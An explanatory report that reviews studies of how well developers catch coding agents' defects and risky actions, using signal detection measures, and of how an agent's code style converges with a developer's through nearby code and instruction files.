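# Whether developers can still audit an AI coding agent whose style has merged with their own

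## What auditing a coding agent involves

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a software task that a developer describes in ordinary language. It searches the codebase for the relevant files, edits them, runs commands such as tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Early AI coding tools, from about 2021, mostly completed a line or function that the programmer had begun to type. Current agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot, take on whole tasks, and some pass parts of the work to other agents that run in parallel. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites two surveys that show how fast the use of agents has spread. In 2025, 31% of developers reported using them, and in a smaller survey in April 2026, 59% did.

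An audit here means a person's check of an agent's code and actions, with the power to reject them. The auditor is usually the developer who set the task. That developer may have worked with the same agent for months, picking up some of its habits while the agent picked up some of theirs. Finding out whether such a developer still catches the agent's mistakes as reliably as at the start requires knowing what the audit covers and how to measure whether it works.

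### Code and actions

Software teams rarely let new code straight into the main version of a project. The author, human or agent, puts the changes on a separate branch, which is a parallel copy of the project, and opens a pull request, which is a proposal that someone must accept before the changes join the project. In code review, a reviewer reads and tests the changes before accepting them, using a diff that shows which lines were added and removed. GitHub's own agent works within this process. It can push code to its own branch but not directly to the project's default branch, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

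A permission prompt comes earlier, while the agent is still working. The agent requests approval before it runs a command or changes a file, and the developer allows or refuses it. The request may be to install a package, delete a folder or open a file that holds passwords. Many developers approve whole classes of action in advance so the agent stops less often.

Developers need to check an agent's actions as well as its code because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving any trace in the finished code. Checking actions also takes a different kind of judgement. A reviewer can return to a diff, run it or show it to a colleague, but a developer answering an approval prompt has to predict the effects of something that has not happened yet, often in the middle of other work. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners,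 one of whom had approved an action and then watched the agent do something unexpected.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully may not review its actions as carefully. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, and 61% of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. These are self-reported habits, and the figure does not count mistakes, because approving a familiar, harmless command without close review can be sensible. Even so, the result means we can learn little about how well developers supervise an agent's actions by studying only how they review code.

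In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 more. Nine of the thirteen, all working in fields they knew, reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, working in unfamiliar fields, set the requirements but did not necessarily read the code. They were sceptical of the agent's decisions and monitored what the program did, and two of them refused software packages that the agent tried to install. So even careful professionals audited differently when they did not know the field. The study dates from autumn 2025 and observed each person only once, so it shows how developers audit agents but not how months of collaboration affect them.

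In the later survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of respondents reviewed generated code by comparing it with the requirements, 56% inspected diffs and 38% relied on automated tests. About half found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Only 20% logged or audited the agent's actions.

### The invoice function

Suppose a developer has spent six months building a billing service with the same agent. The agent's code now follows the developer's naming and layout, partly because at the start of each session it reads an instruction file, a standing text of rules and preferences. The developer asks for a function that returns an invoice by its number, and the agent writes, in simplified form:

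```
def get_invoice(number):
    require_login()
    return invoices.find(number=number)
```

The developer could have written this function, which looks up an invoice by its number. It checks that the caller has logged in but not that the caller owns the invoice, so anyone with an account can read the whole company's billing by trying one number after another. Adding the condition `owner=current_user` to the last line fixes this.

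The six months and the borrowed style are fictional, but the flaw is common enough that MITRE's standard public catalogue of software weaknesses lists it as *CWE-639*, "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key". *AuthProbe* (2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who the caller is, from authorization, which determines whether that caller may do a particular thing to a particular object. The invoice function authenticates the caller but doesn't check authorization. The login line may even make the flaw harder to notice, since a reviewer who looks for a security check will find one.

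Flaws of this kind are common in software written by AI. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined 1,186 vulnerabilities in publicly deployed applications whose developers left most of the coding to AI. About two thirds were rated critical or high in severity, and access control failures were among the main groups. Many of those developers probably reviewed very little of the code, so the count is better evidence of what agents produce than of what an attentive auditor would let through.

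An attentive auditor could let this function through because no line in it is wrong by itself. Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same function as their model case in *ABSENTIA*, and observe that it would be correct, unchanged, in an application where invoices are shared documents. It is wrong here because each invoice in this business has one owner, and nothing elsewhere in the program has already restricted callers to their own records. To catch the error, the reviewer has to know the ownership rule and notice that nothing enforces it.

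Automated tools struggle for the same reason. Duarte and colleagues collected 30 published flaws of this family from 25 open-source projects. The code scanners CodeQL and Semgrep found none of them, and an AI agent that searched without a set procedure found 3. The same model found 19 when it followed a procedure that covered each application one route at a time (a route is an address at which the application accepts requests). For each route, the model worked out what the route ought to guarantee, then looked for a request that would break the guarantee. An AI verifier confirmed only about half of the findings from this procedure. The model was equally capable in both conditions, but without the procedure it lacked a reason to check the right thing in the right place, as a human reviewer can too.

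The invoice function contains a silent defect, which is an error in code that runs and passes the available tests. An ordinary test logs in as a customer, requests that customer's invoice and gets it. To expose the flaw, someone has to think of logging in as one customer and requesting another's invoice. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how people oversee an agent during short Python tasks. The tasks included planted errors of this general kind, which participants could find only by inspecting the code carefully, reasoning about the requirements or running extra tests.

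### Ability and willingness to approve

Two rates describe how well an audit works. The catch rate is the share of defects or dangerous actions that the reviewer stops. The false alarm rate is the share of sound changes that the reviewer stops. Neither rate is much use without the other, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but brings the project to a halt.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, uses these two rates to measure a reviewer's ability to tell defective changes from sound ones and their willingness to approve changes. The theory assumes that every change arouses some suspicion, and that defective changes arouse more on average. The two groups overlap because some sound code looks odd and some defective code, including the invoice function, looks fine. The reviewer stops a change when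 suspicion passes a threshold, called the criterion. Which changes get through depends on how far apart the two groups are and where the threshold lies.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas. With H for the catch rate and F for the false alarm rate,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z is the inverse normal function. It takes a proportion and returns the point on a standard bell curve below which that proportion of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84, z(0.20) is −0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64. The quantity d′ (read "d-prime") is the distance between the two groups. It measures how well the reviewer can tell defective changes from sound ones, and it is 0 for someone who cannot tell them apart. The quantity c is the position of the threshold. It is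 0 when the reviewer leans neither way, positive when they lean towards approval and negative when they lean towards rejection.

In the first month, a reviewer might catch 80% of defects and wrongly stop 20% of sound changes, which gives a d′ of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 and a c of 0. Six months later, the catch rate has dropped to 50%. We need the false alarm rate to explain the drop. If it has fallen to 5%, d′ is 0 + 1.64 = 1.64, so the reviewer tells good code from bad almost as well as before but is more willing to approve changes. If it is still 20%, d′ is 0 + 0.84 = 0.84, so the reviewer has lost half the ability to tell them apart. The table applies these rates to 200 changes, of which 20 are defective.

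| Reviewer | H | F | d′ | c | Defects missed (of 20) | Sound changes stopped (of 180) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month one | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0.00 | 4 | 36 |
| Month six, readier to approve | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 10 | 9 |
| Month six, less able | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 10 | 36 |

The less able reviewer's c has also risen, to 0.42, although this person treats sound code exactly as before. It rose because c is measured from the midpoint between the two groups, and that midpoint moved as defective changes came to look more like sound ones.

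The table also shows that a single accuracy score can be badly misleading. The reviewer in month one decides correctly on 80% of the 200 changes. The reviewer who has become readier to approve decides correctly on 90.5%, but misses two and a half times as many defects. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point using AI models as reviewers. Five models accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. When the recommendations came with more detailed accounts of the work behind them, the models still caught nearly every error, but the most susceptible model went from wrongly rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. Its threshold for rejection had changed, while its ability to detect errors held up. That shift was towards suspicion, whereas the fear with a long and comfortable collaboration is a shift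 towards approval. The evidence of each error was also always visible in the study, which is not true of the invoice function.

The two kinds of decline need different remedies. A reviewer who has become readier to approve can decide to be stricter and stop changes over smaller doubts. If the false alarm rate goes back up to 20%, the catch rate returns to about 79%. A reviewer who has become less able to spot defects can also be stricter, but catching 80% of them again would mean stopping half of all the sound changes, 90 out of 180, and few teams would tolerate that for long. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a similar problem in factories, where quality inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in their criterion, and remedies designed for that would fail if the inspectors had become less able to see the faults.

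"Checking harder" can mean reading more closely as well as being stricter. If d′ fell only because the reviewer had stopped reading closely, closer reading will restore it. But if the reviewer has forgotten that invoices have owners, or never thinks to ask about them, trying harder won't remind them to check ownership.

These measures assume that both groups follow bell curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that simple yes-or-no decisions cannot test this assumption and that equal width is often doubtful. When the widths differ, d′ changes with the criterion, so a gap as small as 1.68 against 1.64 is not evidence of a real difference in sensitivity. The formulas also fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, which easily happens when each participant sees only a few defects. Researchers then have to adjust the counts.

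Auditing is harder to measure in real projects than in the laboratory because nobody has a list of the defects that everyone missed, so the share that reviewers catch is unknown. Project records mostly show approvals. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that reviewers approve more of the agents' pull requests as they gain experience with the agents. This could be because reviewers apply a laxer threshold, because they have become worse at spotting defects, or because the code has improved.

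Months of shared work might weaken the audit in four ways. Code in the developer's own style may look right before the developer has properly read it. The developer and agent may develop shared errors, which are mistakes the agent tends to make and the developer tends to miss. The developer may also pay less attention, either through automation complacency (monitoring a system less because it is usually right) or habituation (responding less to a prompt after seeing it hundreds of times). Finally, a developer who no longer writes such code by hand may lose the skill needed to judge it, which is called deskilling.

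## How well developers catch an agent's mistakes in a single task

To tell whether months of collaboration lower a developer's catch rate, we need to know the rate at the start. *Looks Fine to Me*, the October 2026 experiment with planted errors, provides the most detailed measurement. Its 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Of these participants, 6 rated themselves as beginners, 23 as intermediate programmers and 7 as advanced.

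The tasks resembled small features of a gym's software, such as adding up members' charges or building a waiting list. The agent wrote each function directly into the file. Participants could then read and edit it, run it on their own inputs and question the agent about it. Before they could submit the function, it had to pass a set of automatic checks whose contents were hidden from them. The researchers told them at the start that these checks covered only basic functionality, so passing did not mean the code met every requirement.

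The researchers decided in advance what the agent would first produce. Each participant received two correct functions, two with a silent defect and two with an obvious error that made the checks fail and triggered a comment explaining the problem. The tasks came in two rounds of three, with one of each kind per round. Participants saw how their first three solutions had done before starting the second round.

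Participants readily noticed the errors that made the checks fail, but they repaired only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the study has a result.

### From checking to repair

In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did more than run the compulsory checks. In 23 of those cases, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the example that came with the task or asking the agent to check its code without telling it what to look for. In 40 cases, the participant made a targeted check, looking into something that could go wrong given that task's requirements. Five of these checks addressed a plausible risk unrelated to the defect, while the other 35 produced evidence that could expose it, such as a wrong total on the screen. In 5 of those 35 cases, the participant did not see what the evidence meant. In the other 30, the participant recognised the defect, and in 26 of them repaired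 it. Participants also repaired two defects without a targeted check, for a total of 28.

| Stage reached | Both rounds (71 defects) | Round one (36) | Round two (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some extra checking | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| Checking relevant to the task | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Evidence that exposes the defect | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Defect recognised | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Defect repaired by this route | 26 | 9 | 17 |
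| Defect repaired by any route | 28 | 10 | 18 |

Of the 43 defects that survived, 29 did so because the participant never checked the agent's work against the task's requirements. Only nine survived after the participant had produced evidence of the error.

In the billing task, a reasonable test could miss the error. The function had to work out what each member owed from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. A cancelled charge counts for nothing, whereas a refund reduces the total. The planted defect ignored refunds as if they were cancellations. If a participant entered an approved charge of 50 and a cancelled charge of 20, the faulty function would return 50, which is correct. If the participant entered a charge of 50 and a refund of 50, it would still return 50, although the right answer is 0.

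A reviewer can read the requirements, think about what could go wrong, and test cancellations, yet learn nothing about refunds. The invoice function in the previous section would also pass ordinary tests. In both cases, the reviewer has to suspect the specific mistake to write a test that reveals it. The reviewer could read the code instead, but that works only if they have the refund rule in mind when they reach the line that breaks it.

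Even so, the billing defect was the easiest of the six, and 9 of the 12 participants who met it repaired it. Only 1 of 12 repaired the hardest, which was in a function that merged overlapping classes in the same room. The agent had written `<=` where the code needed `<`, so the function combined a class that ended at ten and another that began at ten into a single booking. The overall figure of 39% is an average over six defects that the researchers chose, and a different six could have produced a very different figure.

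### Skill, time and confidence

Better programmers caught more defects. Beginners repaired 17% of their silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The trend is statistically significant, although the sample included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. There was no detectable difference in defects caught or in thoroughness between people who often handed multi-step work to AI and people who rarely did. This comparison covered experience with agents in general, so we can infer little from it about developers who spend months with one agent on one codebase.

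Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the gap doesn't prove that slower checking finds more errors. When they caught the defect, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, 62% against 43%, which fits with pausing to read or think. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish catches from misses.

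Participants' confidence ratings were almost useless as a warning that they had missed a defect. In 34 (79%) of the 43 misses with a confidence rating, the participant rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Ratings of how thoroughly participants had checked the agent's work were more informative when compared within each person. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a full point more thorough on the one they caught. But they gave these ratings after the task, when finding a bug had already given them a reason to feel thorough.

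The catch rate rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second. The share of participants who did some extra checking stayed about the same, at about 92% in the first round and 91% in the second. Participants improved most clearly at recognising a defect. They overlooked the meaning of revealing evidence in 4 of 15 cases in the first round and 1 of 20 in the second. Task-relevant checking also increased, but by too little to rule out chance.

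Feedback between the rounds probably contributed. One participant who had been sure of all three solutions began to suspect a trap after learning that one had failed. Practice with the format may also have helped, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. In ordinary work, developers rarely find out right away which defects they have approved. Even with this feedback, participants' confidence on silent-defect tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

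An obvious failure may also make developers more attentive for a short time. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task whose checks had failed, compared with 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but the 11 cases came from only six people. Across the whole experiment, participants caught 39% of silent defects before they had seen a visible failure and 40% afterwards. The researchers treat the effect as suggestive, and it would take a larger study to establish how long it lasts.

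Other features of the experiment limit how well its results apply to working developers. The functions were short, and one participant admitted to checking less because nothing was at stake. A developer responsible for a real billing system might take more care, but would also have far more code to read. Two thirds of the tasks came with faulty code, probably a much higher share than most developers see from a current agent, and this should have made participants more suspicious than usual. The study also does not report how often participants rejected or broke correct code, so we cannot calculate d′ or c.

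### Judging a single line

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, measured both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a result meets a condition and raises an error if it doesn't. Assertions are much shorter than the functions they describe, so some researchers have proposed that developers review AI-written assertions instead of the full code. This only works if developers can tell correct assertions from incorrect ones.

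In an online survey, 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers, each judged ten assertions that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models had written. They accepted 74% of the correct assertions but identified only 49% of the incorrect ones. In the previous section's terms, their catch rate was 0.49 and their false alarm rate 0.26. The formulas give a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of about 0.3, so these programmers were weak at telling correct assertions from incorrect ones and leaned towards approval. The calculation is rough because it pools people who may have used different thresholds.

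One function in the survey returned the sorted elements common to two lists, without repeats. The faulty assertion kept repeats from the first list. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion passes only for [1, 1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion identified it as wrong, whereas 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. The assertion includes a condition that each value occur exactly once in the result, so it appears to handle repeats. A reader has to try it on a first list with repeats to see that it doesn't.

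The programmers' confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 regardless of whether the assertion was right or whether they judged it correctly. They took an average of 123 seconds to identify a wrong assertion and 97 seconds to accept one by mistake. Repair work cannot explain the longer time here, because there was nothing to repair, but programmers who spot something odd may slow down to confirm it.

A follow-up study with ten people who thought aloud supports that reading. When participants judged an assertion to be wrong, they usually worked through a counterexample, but mostly to confirm an existing suspicion. People who suspected nothing seldom looked for one. Instead, they compared the assertion's clauses with the description of the function. This works well when a requirement is plainly missing, but poorly when every clause seems to have a match.

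Kaufman and colleagues attached plain-English comments of varying quality to the assertions. Even accurate comments did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no comment. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required were worse than accurate ones, and they raised confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 compared with no comment. This result matters beyond assertions because coding agents routinely describe their own changes, and a partial summary can make reviewers think they understand the code when they do not.

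Unlike *Looks Fine to Me*, this survey found no link between programming experience and success. The difference in tasks might explain this. The survey asked people to judge a line by reading it, whereas participants with a coding agent could write tests and rewrite the function, which gives skilled programmers more opportunities to use their skill. The difference in results could also be due to chance, because the agent experiment had so few beginners.

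### Security bugs in the finished code

A longer line of research has tested whether programmers produce less secure software when they have an AI assistant. These studies inspect the finished code, which contains both the programmer's own mistakes and the assistant's mistakes that the programmer let through, so they do not yield a catch rate. They do show which mistakes remain after a person has had the chance to check, and some included larger numbers of professionals.

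The two best-known early studies appear to contradict each other. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, up to two hours for a set of small security tasks. All of them could search the web, and 33 could also consult an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model, while the other 14 could not. The table gives the share of each group whose answer was fully secure on the five tasks the researchers analysed.

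| Task | With assistant | Without assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from a permitted folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number as text (C) | 21% | 14% |

In the database task, 36% of the assisted group wrote code open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types part of a database command into a form and the program executes it. In the other group, 7% did (one person out of 14). When the researchers combined all five tasks and adjusted for security training, student status and programming experience, the disadvantage of having the assistant fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.056).

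The groups differed more consistently in confidence. On every task, the assisted group on average rated their answers as more secure than the unassisted group rated theirs. Among assisted participants, the insecure answers tended to come from those who trusted the assistant most. Most secure answers differed considerably from anything the assistant had suggested, so their writers had either edited the suggestions heavily or done the work themselves.

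Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Lost at C*. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, a language in which small memory-handling mistakes can create security holes. Half of the students received code suggestions from a smaller Codex model. The researchers compared the groups with a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a treatment's side effects stay within a tolerable limit. They concluded that the assisted students' rate of severe bugs per line exceeded that of the others by no more than 10%, the limit they had set.

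The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Perry and colleagues saw the disadvantage in Python and JavaScript tasks, where security mostly depended on knowing which library, cipher or form of database query is safe. They found no clear difference in their one C task, and Sandoval and colleagues studied only C. Sandoval's students also had two weeks and a set of ready-made tests, while Perry's participants had two hours for all their tasks.

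The result also depended on the measure. Assisted students wrote more code, which lowers their rate of bugs per line. They had 2.21 severe bugs per function that compiled, slightly more than the 2.09 for the other students. Both studies were also small enough to miss moderate effects in either direction.

*Lost at C* comes closer than the other study to measuring an audit, because it traced each bug in the assisted students' code to its origin. The students had written 60% of the code and 63% of the bugs themselves, and nearly all the rest came from suggestions they had accepted, with or without changes. The accepted suggestions were therefore about as buggy as the students' own code, so the students had not filtered them well enough to make them safer. The study also followed one common memory error through the history of 24 students' files, and in 17 of them the error first appeared in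 a suggestion. When students made the error first, the model often repeated it in later suggestions.

Both studies tested models that are now obsolete, and neither tested an agent that completes whole tasks. Two user studies from 2026 used newer assistants and more experienced programmers. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) recruited 159 developers, most of them freelancers, to build part of a web application with user accounts. One third used the free version of Google's Gemini, one third used the paid version and one third used no AI. The researchers scored each working solution from 0 to 5 for avoiding five kinds of vulnerability. Solutions averaged 2.07 with free Gemini, 2.26 with paid Gemini and 1.81 without AI, and the differences were not statistically significant.

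Of the solutions written without AI, 40% stored passwords unsafely, compared with 19% of those written with Gemini. But more than 90% of the solutions in every group lacked protection against cross-site request forgery, in which another website causes a logged-in user's browser to send a request the user never intended. The assistant seems to have helped with a well-known danger but hardly at all with one that most of these developers also overlooked. Developers with more programming experience scored somewhat better, though the correlation was weak, and security experience made no significant difference.

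Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks, one to do with GitHub Copilot and one without. The easier task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The harder one was to let a program read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. On the harder task, 20 of 22 developers got the program working with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and the average time fell from 62 minutes to 23.

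None of the solutions the researchers examined was fully secure, with or without Copilot, although the developers knew security would count. For example, none of the encrypted connections included a check that the server's certificate belonged to the intended server. Developers acknowledged that their code was insecure in only 3 of 44 tasks with Copilot and 8 of 44 without it. That difference could be due to chance, so the study does not confirm the earlier finding that an assistant makes people more overconfident. It shows that professionals can be very overconfident without one too.

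Only two of the developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. One asked it to review the finished Gmail program and received several useful recommendations, but handed in the code without acting on them. The other asked it to double-check the connection code, and Copilot removed a serious flaw. Mousavi and colleagues later reopened 38 of the chat sessions and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. It then corrected an outdated or unspecified encryption standard in 13 of 14 cases and added the missing server check in 42%, but did not adequately fix any of the flaws in the Gmail task. Asking about security would therefore have removed only some of the defects.

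*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), which combined interviews and observed coding sessions with 15 professional engineers, also found that assistants left out security measures unless someone explicitly asked for them. The missing ownership check in the invoice function is this kind of omission.

Tests of model output alone produce more alarming numbers, but they estimate how many defects reach the reviewer, not how many the reviewer catches. Mousavi and colleagues cite an early test in which about 40% of Copilot's suggestions contained security flaws, and an earlier study of their own in which about 70% of ChatGPT's solutions to security tasks misused the relevant library. In both cases, no developer had a chance to reject or correct the code. These tests still matter to the audit because many agents leave security review to the user, as *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*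 points out, and many users lack the expertise to do it.

### The effort of checking

Checking an assistant's code takes effort even when the assistant saves work elsewhere. According to a review on CHI 2026 map, a website covering papers from the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, *When Help Hurts* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using the same AI model with working unaided. The study had 60 participants complete three Python tasks. The assistance reduced workload, saved time and improved correctness, but stress and fatigue rose from task to task, partly because of the burden of verifying the AI's code. The researchers estimated that burden from failed runs, rewritten code, pauses, switches between activities and the time until the code first compiled. Apart from a small check the next day, the study covered a single session, so it cannot show whether people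 get used to the burden or find ways around it.

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that AI assistance increased workload when people had to understand existing code. The increase appeared for short and long programs and for programmers at every level of experience. The researchers attribute it to participants having to compare the AI's account of the code with their own, while still having to understand the code themselves. The two results are compatible if an assistant saves effort mainly on writing, because someone reading existing code has nothing to write. Reviewing an agent's pull request is closer to reading existing code than to writing new code.

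Most developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said that agents had reduced their workload, but many also found supervising them mentally demanding. Respondents who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, so the survey does not show that awareness makes developers careless.

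Because checking takes effort, people do it selectively. Before the main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times they had accepted its output without much scrutiny. They described checking less when little was at stake, when time was short or when the AI had been doing well. Some had chosen to check less, which can be sensible when an error would do little harm. Others did so without realizing it until later, for instance when a source the AI had cited turned out not to exist.

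*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes how 17 experienced developers manage the effort of oversight at work. Before the agent writes any code, they configure what it may do and plan the task with it. They then monitor it while it runs and review the result. The experiments largely left out the preparation before coding; they supplied the task and measured what people did with the answer. A developer who agrees with the agent beforehand that refunds reduce a balance may prevent the billing defect, or at least know to test for it.

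Many of these developers nonetheless found the agent's code hard to review, and they described shortcuts such as treating passing tests as proof that it was correct. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* who relied on the supplied checks similarly said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all 17 used agents regularly, so less experienced developers may rely on other shortcuts. The interviews also can't show how many defects got through as a result.

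## How a developer's style and an agent's style converge

In the experiments described so far, the agent had not previously worked with the person reviewing its code. On a long project, the agent's code comes to resemble the developer's, and the developer's code may come to resemble the agent's. This growing similarity is style convergence. The evidence that agents adapt to a project is much stronger than the evidence that developers adapt to an agent.

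An agent starts each session without any memory of the project, as Ghimire and Damian (2026) point out in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* The model isn't retrained on the developer's work, so its code can come to resemble theirs only through text it reads, such as the project's code, an instruction file or notes from earlier sessions.

### What can converge

"Merged style" can mean that the developer's code and the agent's are alike in surface form, in design habits or in assumptions about what can go wrong. Surface form covers names, layout and the order of lines. Design habits are recurring choices about structure and libraries, such as whether each function handles its own errors or passes them to a central handler. The assumptions determine which checks a programmer thinks to include, and often leave no trace in the code.

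Suppose the billing service has no invoice functions yet, but the developer once wrote this one for price lists:

```
def get_price_list(number):
    require_login()
    return price_lists.find(number=number)
```

Every customer may see every price list, so the function is correct. When the developer asks for an invoice function, the agent finds this one and uses it as a model. It writes the `get_invoice` function from the first section, with the same kind of name, the same login line and the same way of looking up a record.

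The two functions match in surface form and design habits. But the price list function is correct only if any logged-in customer may read the record, which isn't true of invoices. The safe version of `get_invoice`, with `owner=current_user` added, would fit the developer's style just as well, so a reviewer can't tell from the style which version they are looking at. This would be true even if familiar code had no effect on how carefully they read.

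### Copying the surrounding code

Before writing a new function, an agent usually searches the project for similar ones, and the code it finds becomes part of the model's input. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, measured how strongly this existing code influences what the agent writes. They built a small task-management web application and asked four agents, two running Claude models and two running GPT models, to add a route. They studied six choices where either option would pass the tests, such as whether to name a field `project_id` or `projectId` and whether to handle an error on the spot or centrally.

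With no existing routes to read, all four agents preferred the same option for each choice and picked it in 359 of 360 runs. When every existing route used the opposite option, the agents followed the existing code, again in 359 of 360 runs. The instructions in the second condition asked them to follow the project's conventions, as instructions in many real projects do, but did not mention the choice being tested.

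The agents followed nearby code far more than code elsewhere. The new route dealt with tasks, and the application had three files for tasks and three for projects. The agents adopted the less common option 96% of the time when only the task files used it, but 4% of the time when only the project files did.

The number of examples poorly predicted what the agent would do. In one test, an agent followed a single example in 11 of 15 runs when it was in the file that listed tasks, but never followed two examples in the other task files. An agent may therefore pick up a habit from one influential file, even if the developer has mostly abandoned that habit elsewhere.

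Zhu and colleagues also tested four open-source projects in Python, Go and TypeScript. All 945 working solutions that they could classify handled errors the same way as the nearest code, and 85% used the same format for a successful response. These results cover surface form and some design habits. Both options were always acceptable, so the results do not show whether an agent recognises when a precedent is unsafe.

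An agent that edits a developer's code also stays close to it. In *code_transformed*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave six models programming contest problems, with or without a person's working solution to revise. They compared the results with the person's code using cosine similarity, on which two programs score 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Depending on the model, Python solutions averaged between 0.21 and 0.27 when written from scratch and between 0.50 and 0.85 when revised. Part of that gap comes from the instruction to revise, since a revision is bound to resemble its original.

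Over several months, the surrounding code stops being purely the developer's. Each function written by the agent that the developer accepts becomes an example for the next one. An agent that seems to have learned the developer's style may be following its own earlier work, which the developer left in place.

### Instruction files

Developers can also state their preferences in the project's instruction file, usually named `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. Some of these instructions reinforce copying. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) gives the example "Follow the existing code style and conventions." *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) reports that some users go further and want the style of the neighbouring code to override general style guides.

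A specific written rule can stop an agent from following the patterns in existing code. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues made all the existing routes contradict the option they wanted the agents to choose. Without guidance, the agents never chose it in 60 runs. With a rule in the instruction file giving the option priority over existing code, they chose it and passed the tests in all 60. In a related experiment, code examples without such a rule succeeded in only 38 of 60 runs. These were single, concrete rules in short tasks, however, and Ghimire and Damian cite a study that found agents followed instructions less well as a session went on.

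Rules about security could work in the same way, but few developers write them. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 projects and found implementation details in 70.8% of the files and system architecture in 68.1%, but security requirements in only 14.8%. Most files therefore do more to align names and structure than to align assumptions about what can go wrong. A developer could add a rule that every lookup of customer data must check who owns the data, but would have to think of the danger first.

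The files grow through frequent small additions. Ghimire and Damian describe a survey of 99 practitioners in which developers said they changed their rules mainly to correct the AI's errors, usually by forbidding something. They also looked at 160 rule updates and found that the affected code followed the rules more often afterwards. After six months, such a file is largely a record of the mistakes the developer noticed, so it also changes which kinds of errors remain.

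Instruction files can describe a style that the project doesn't have. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others. The code already broke 33 of them (18%) when they were written, and nearly all of those 33 stayed broken. In such a project, the agent finds different design habits in the file and in the code.

### Learning from past work

Instruction files leave out much of what a developer wants, so researchers have tried to extract it from a project's commit history (the stored sequence of accepted changes) or from records of earlier sessions. The agent saves what it learns in a text memory that it loads in later sessions.

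Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Commit*, had an agent practise on 24 past changes to one company's internal project. For each change, the agent attempted the task from a description, without seeing the real solution. It then compared its attempt with the change that the project's experts had accepted, and wrote down what it had got wrong about style, internal tools or structure. The researchers then tested the same model on seven later tasks, with and without these notes.

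In the most successful version of the method, the overlap between the files the agent changed and those the experts had changed rose from 61% to 80%. The agent's changes were on average 159% longer than the experts' without the notes and 69% longer with them.

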